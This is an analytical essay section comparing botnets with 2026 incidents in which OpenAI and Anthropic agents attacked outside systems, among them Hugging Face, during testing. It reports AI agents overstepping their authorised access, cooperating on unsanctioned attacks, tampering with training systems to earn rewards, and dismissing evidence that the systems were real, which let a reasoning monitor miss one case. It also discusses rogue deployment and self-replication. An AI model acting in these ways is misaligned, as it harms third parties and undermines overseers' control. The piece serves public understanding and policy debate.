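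A break-in by Anthropic's own model went unnoticed for about seven months, although the company had a record of what the model did. Police investigating a botnet rarely have such a complete record. Anthropic used its record to reconstruct each attack, but only after somebody searched it properly. Automatic monitoring might find such cases sooner, and Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

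### Rogue agents inside AI companies

METR had already examined whether agents could run without permission inside the companies that build them. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down.

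The Hugging Face attack fits this conclusion fairly well, even though OpenAI had launched the agents and only their cooperation was unauthorised. The agents worked together for days while nobody was trying to stop them, and lost their message boards within hours of OpenAI deciding to act. But the attack was not a hard test of METR's second claim, because the agents were trying to pass an exam, and there is little sign that they were trying to outlast OpenAI's efforts to stop them.

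METR also found agents much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting an opponent's behaviour than at engineering. Kimwolf's operators needed those three skills when they prepared for the next takedown. But the finding applies to models from early 2026, and METR expected that rogue deployments that are harder to shut down would become substantially more plausible within months.

### Coordination without an operator

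Marek decides what his cameras attack and when, but in July hundreds of agents chose a target, divided up the work and shared what they learned without any person directing them. They also built something like a small botnet. One agent wrote a program that made the hijacked Hugging Face machines check a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, much as Marek's cameras check his command server. Botnet history understates the problem in this respect, because an agent had taken over the operator's job and an arrest would not have removed the attack's leader.

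SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the agents' speed and autonomy were new, and that exposed passwords made most of the damage possible once the agents could run code. The usual precautions, such as passwords that expire quickly and accounts with few privileges, would therefore help against agents too.

The agents also depended on a single company, OpenAI, more than almost any botnet does. Their model ran on its hardware, and most of their messages passed through its server. An unplanned stoppage early on 12 July showed how much this mattered. A large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators do not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because of the stoppage and partly because the agents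 had found nothing useful about the scorer. The remaining agents continued until the next day, but no new leader rebuilt the attack before Hugging Face cut them off.

Shutting down the agents did not remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attacks on the server and used them to become administrators again. Mirai's code similarly remained in use after its creators lost interest in it. Defenders who stop a group of agents also have to find its tools and notes, or the next group can use them.

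OpenAI's nine-day delay would have mattered far more if the agents had been copying themselves to other companies' machines. At the pace of Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm, one escaped copy would become about 50 in nine days, and OpenAI would have had no direct way to shut any of them down. Copies would spread more slowly on the real internet, but a company that takes more than a week to recognise its own agents could easily lose the advantage of owning the hardware they run on.

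The attack also had an identifiable party to hold responsible, which botnet attacks usually lack. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities were not prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. His *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control, whose author was convicted under that law. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was less critical, saying "We strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The article said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

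A prosecution would probably influence OpenAI more than the threat of prison influences a botnet operator in Russia. The company has customers, investors and a known address, and it can change how it tests models. Prosecution therefore gives the authorities a way to prevent escapes, but it would do little about agents that had already escaped, or about an open-weight model that a stranger had downloaded and released.

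### Were the agents "rogue"?

Journalists quickly adopted the word "rogue". Chan (2026) referred to OpenAI's "rogue models" in the Associated Press report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Willison preferred "accidental attack" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that Anthropic's models had not "escaped", because their connection was open from the start.

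Vishal Misra, the Columbia computing expert, thinks the word gives the agents too much credit. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," he told Gulf News, and he blamed extremely lax security and training that rewarded agents for communicating. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk and so had no obvious reason to be hard on the company, called the attack negligence.

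Much of OpenAI's evidence supports them. During training, agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or tampering with the systems around them, and in one training run the tampering became more common over time. OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this led them to improvise message boards. The missed alarms support the charge of negligence. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its public products, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold.

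Others see the attack as an early sign of people losing control of AI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay published on Planned Obsolescence. Her report with Wijk and Greenblatt partly supports this view. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned" with the tasks it had set.

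In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that judgment. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model usually continued until the evidence was unmistakable. The internal model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most of its reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Anthropic now blames the models' recklessness and tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, though it found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task.

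Misra and Cotra disagree less than it seems. Training can reward behaviour that nobody wanted, and a company can then fail to notice it until an outsider reports a break-in. Misra explains how this happened, while Cotra worries that it could happen at all. Security failures explain how the agents got out but not why they attacked another company.

The agents' goals matter more for the comparison with botnets. Axios concluded that both companies' models stayed focused on their tests and did not pursue independent goals. Such agents have little reason to resist a shutdown once the test is over. Agents with a long-running task or instructions to keep spreading would have more reason to resist, whether or not anyone called them rogue.

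### Has any population left its owner's hardware?

OpenAI, Anthropic and METR describe no population of AI agents in these incidents that kept itself running outside its owner's hardware. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, but the model stayed at OpenAI. Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself out of the company's control in any of the three incidents it first disclosed. Experts interviewed by Gulf News in September 2026 discussed such a population as a future possibility. Thickstun said he would find the danger more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate on other systems. Palisade's laboratory trials had produced some such evidence in May, though with smaller models than the leading ones he had in mind.

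These accounts run only to about September 2026, so they cannot rule out later cases. They are also a poor way to detect agents already running outside AI companies' control. Anthropic searched records of its own tests, and METR's investigators looked mainly at one week at OpenAI. Neither search would have found an open-weight model on a rented server, and a small group of such agents could exist without any AI company having a record of it. Hugging Face caught its attackers within days, which makes it less likely that a large, aggressive population has gone unnoticed. Quiet agents are harder to rule out, because two of the organisations that Claude broke into learned of it only when Anthropic told them.
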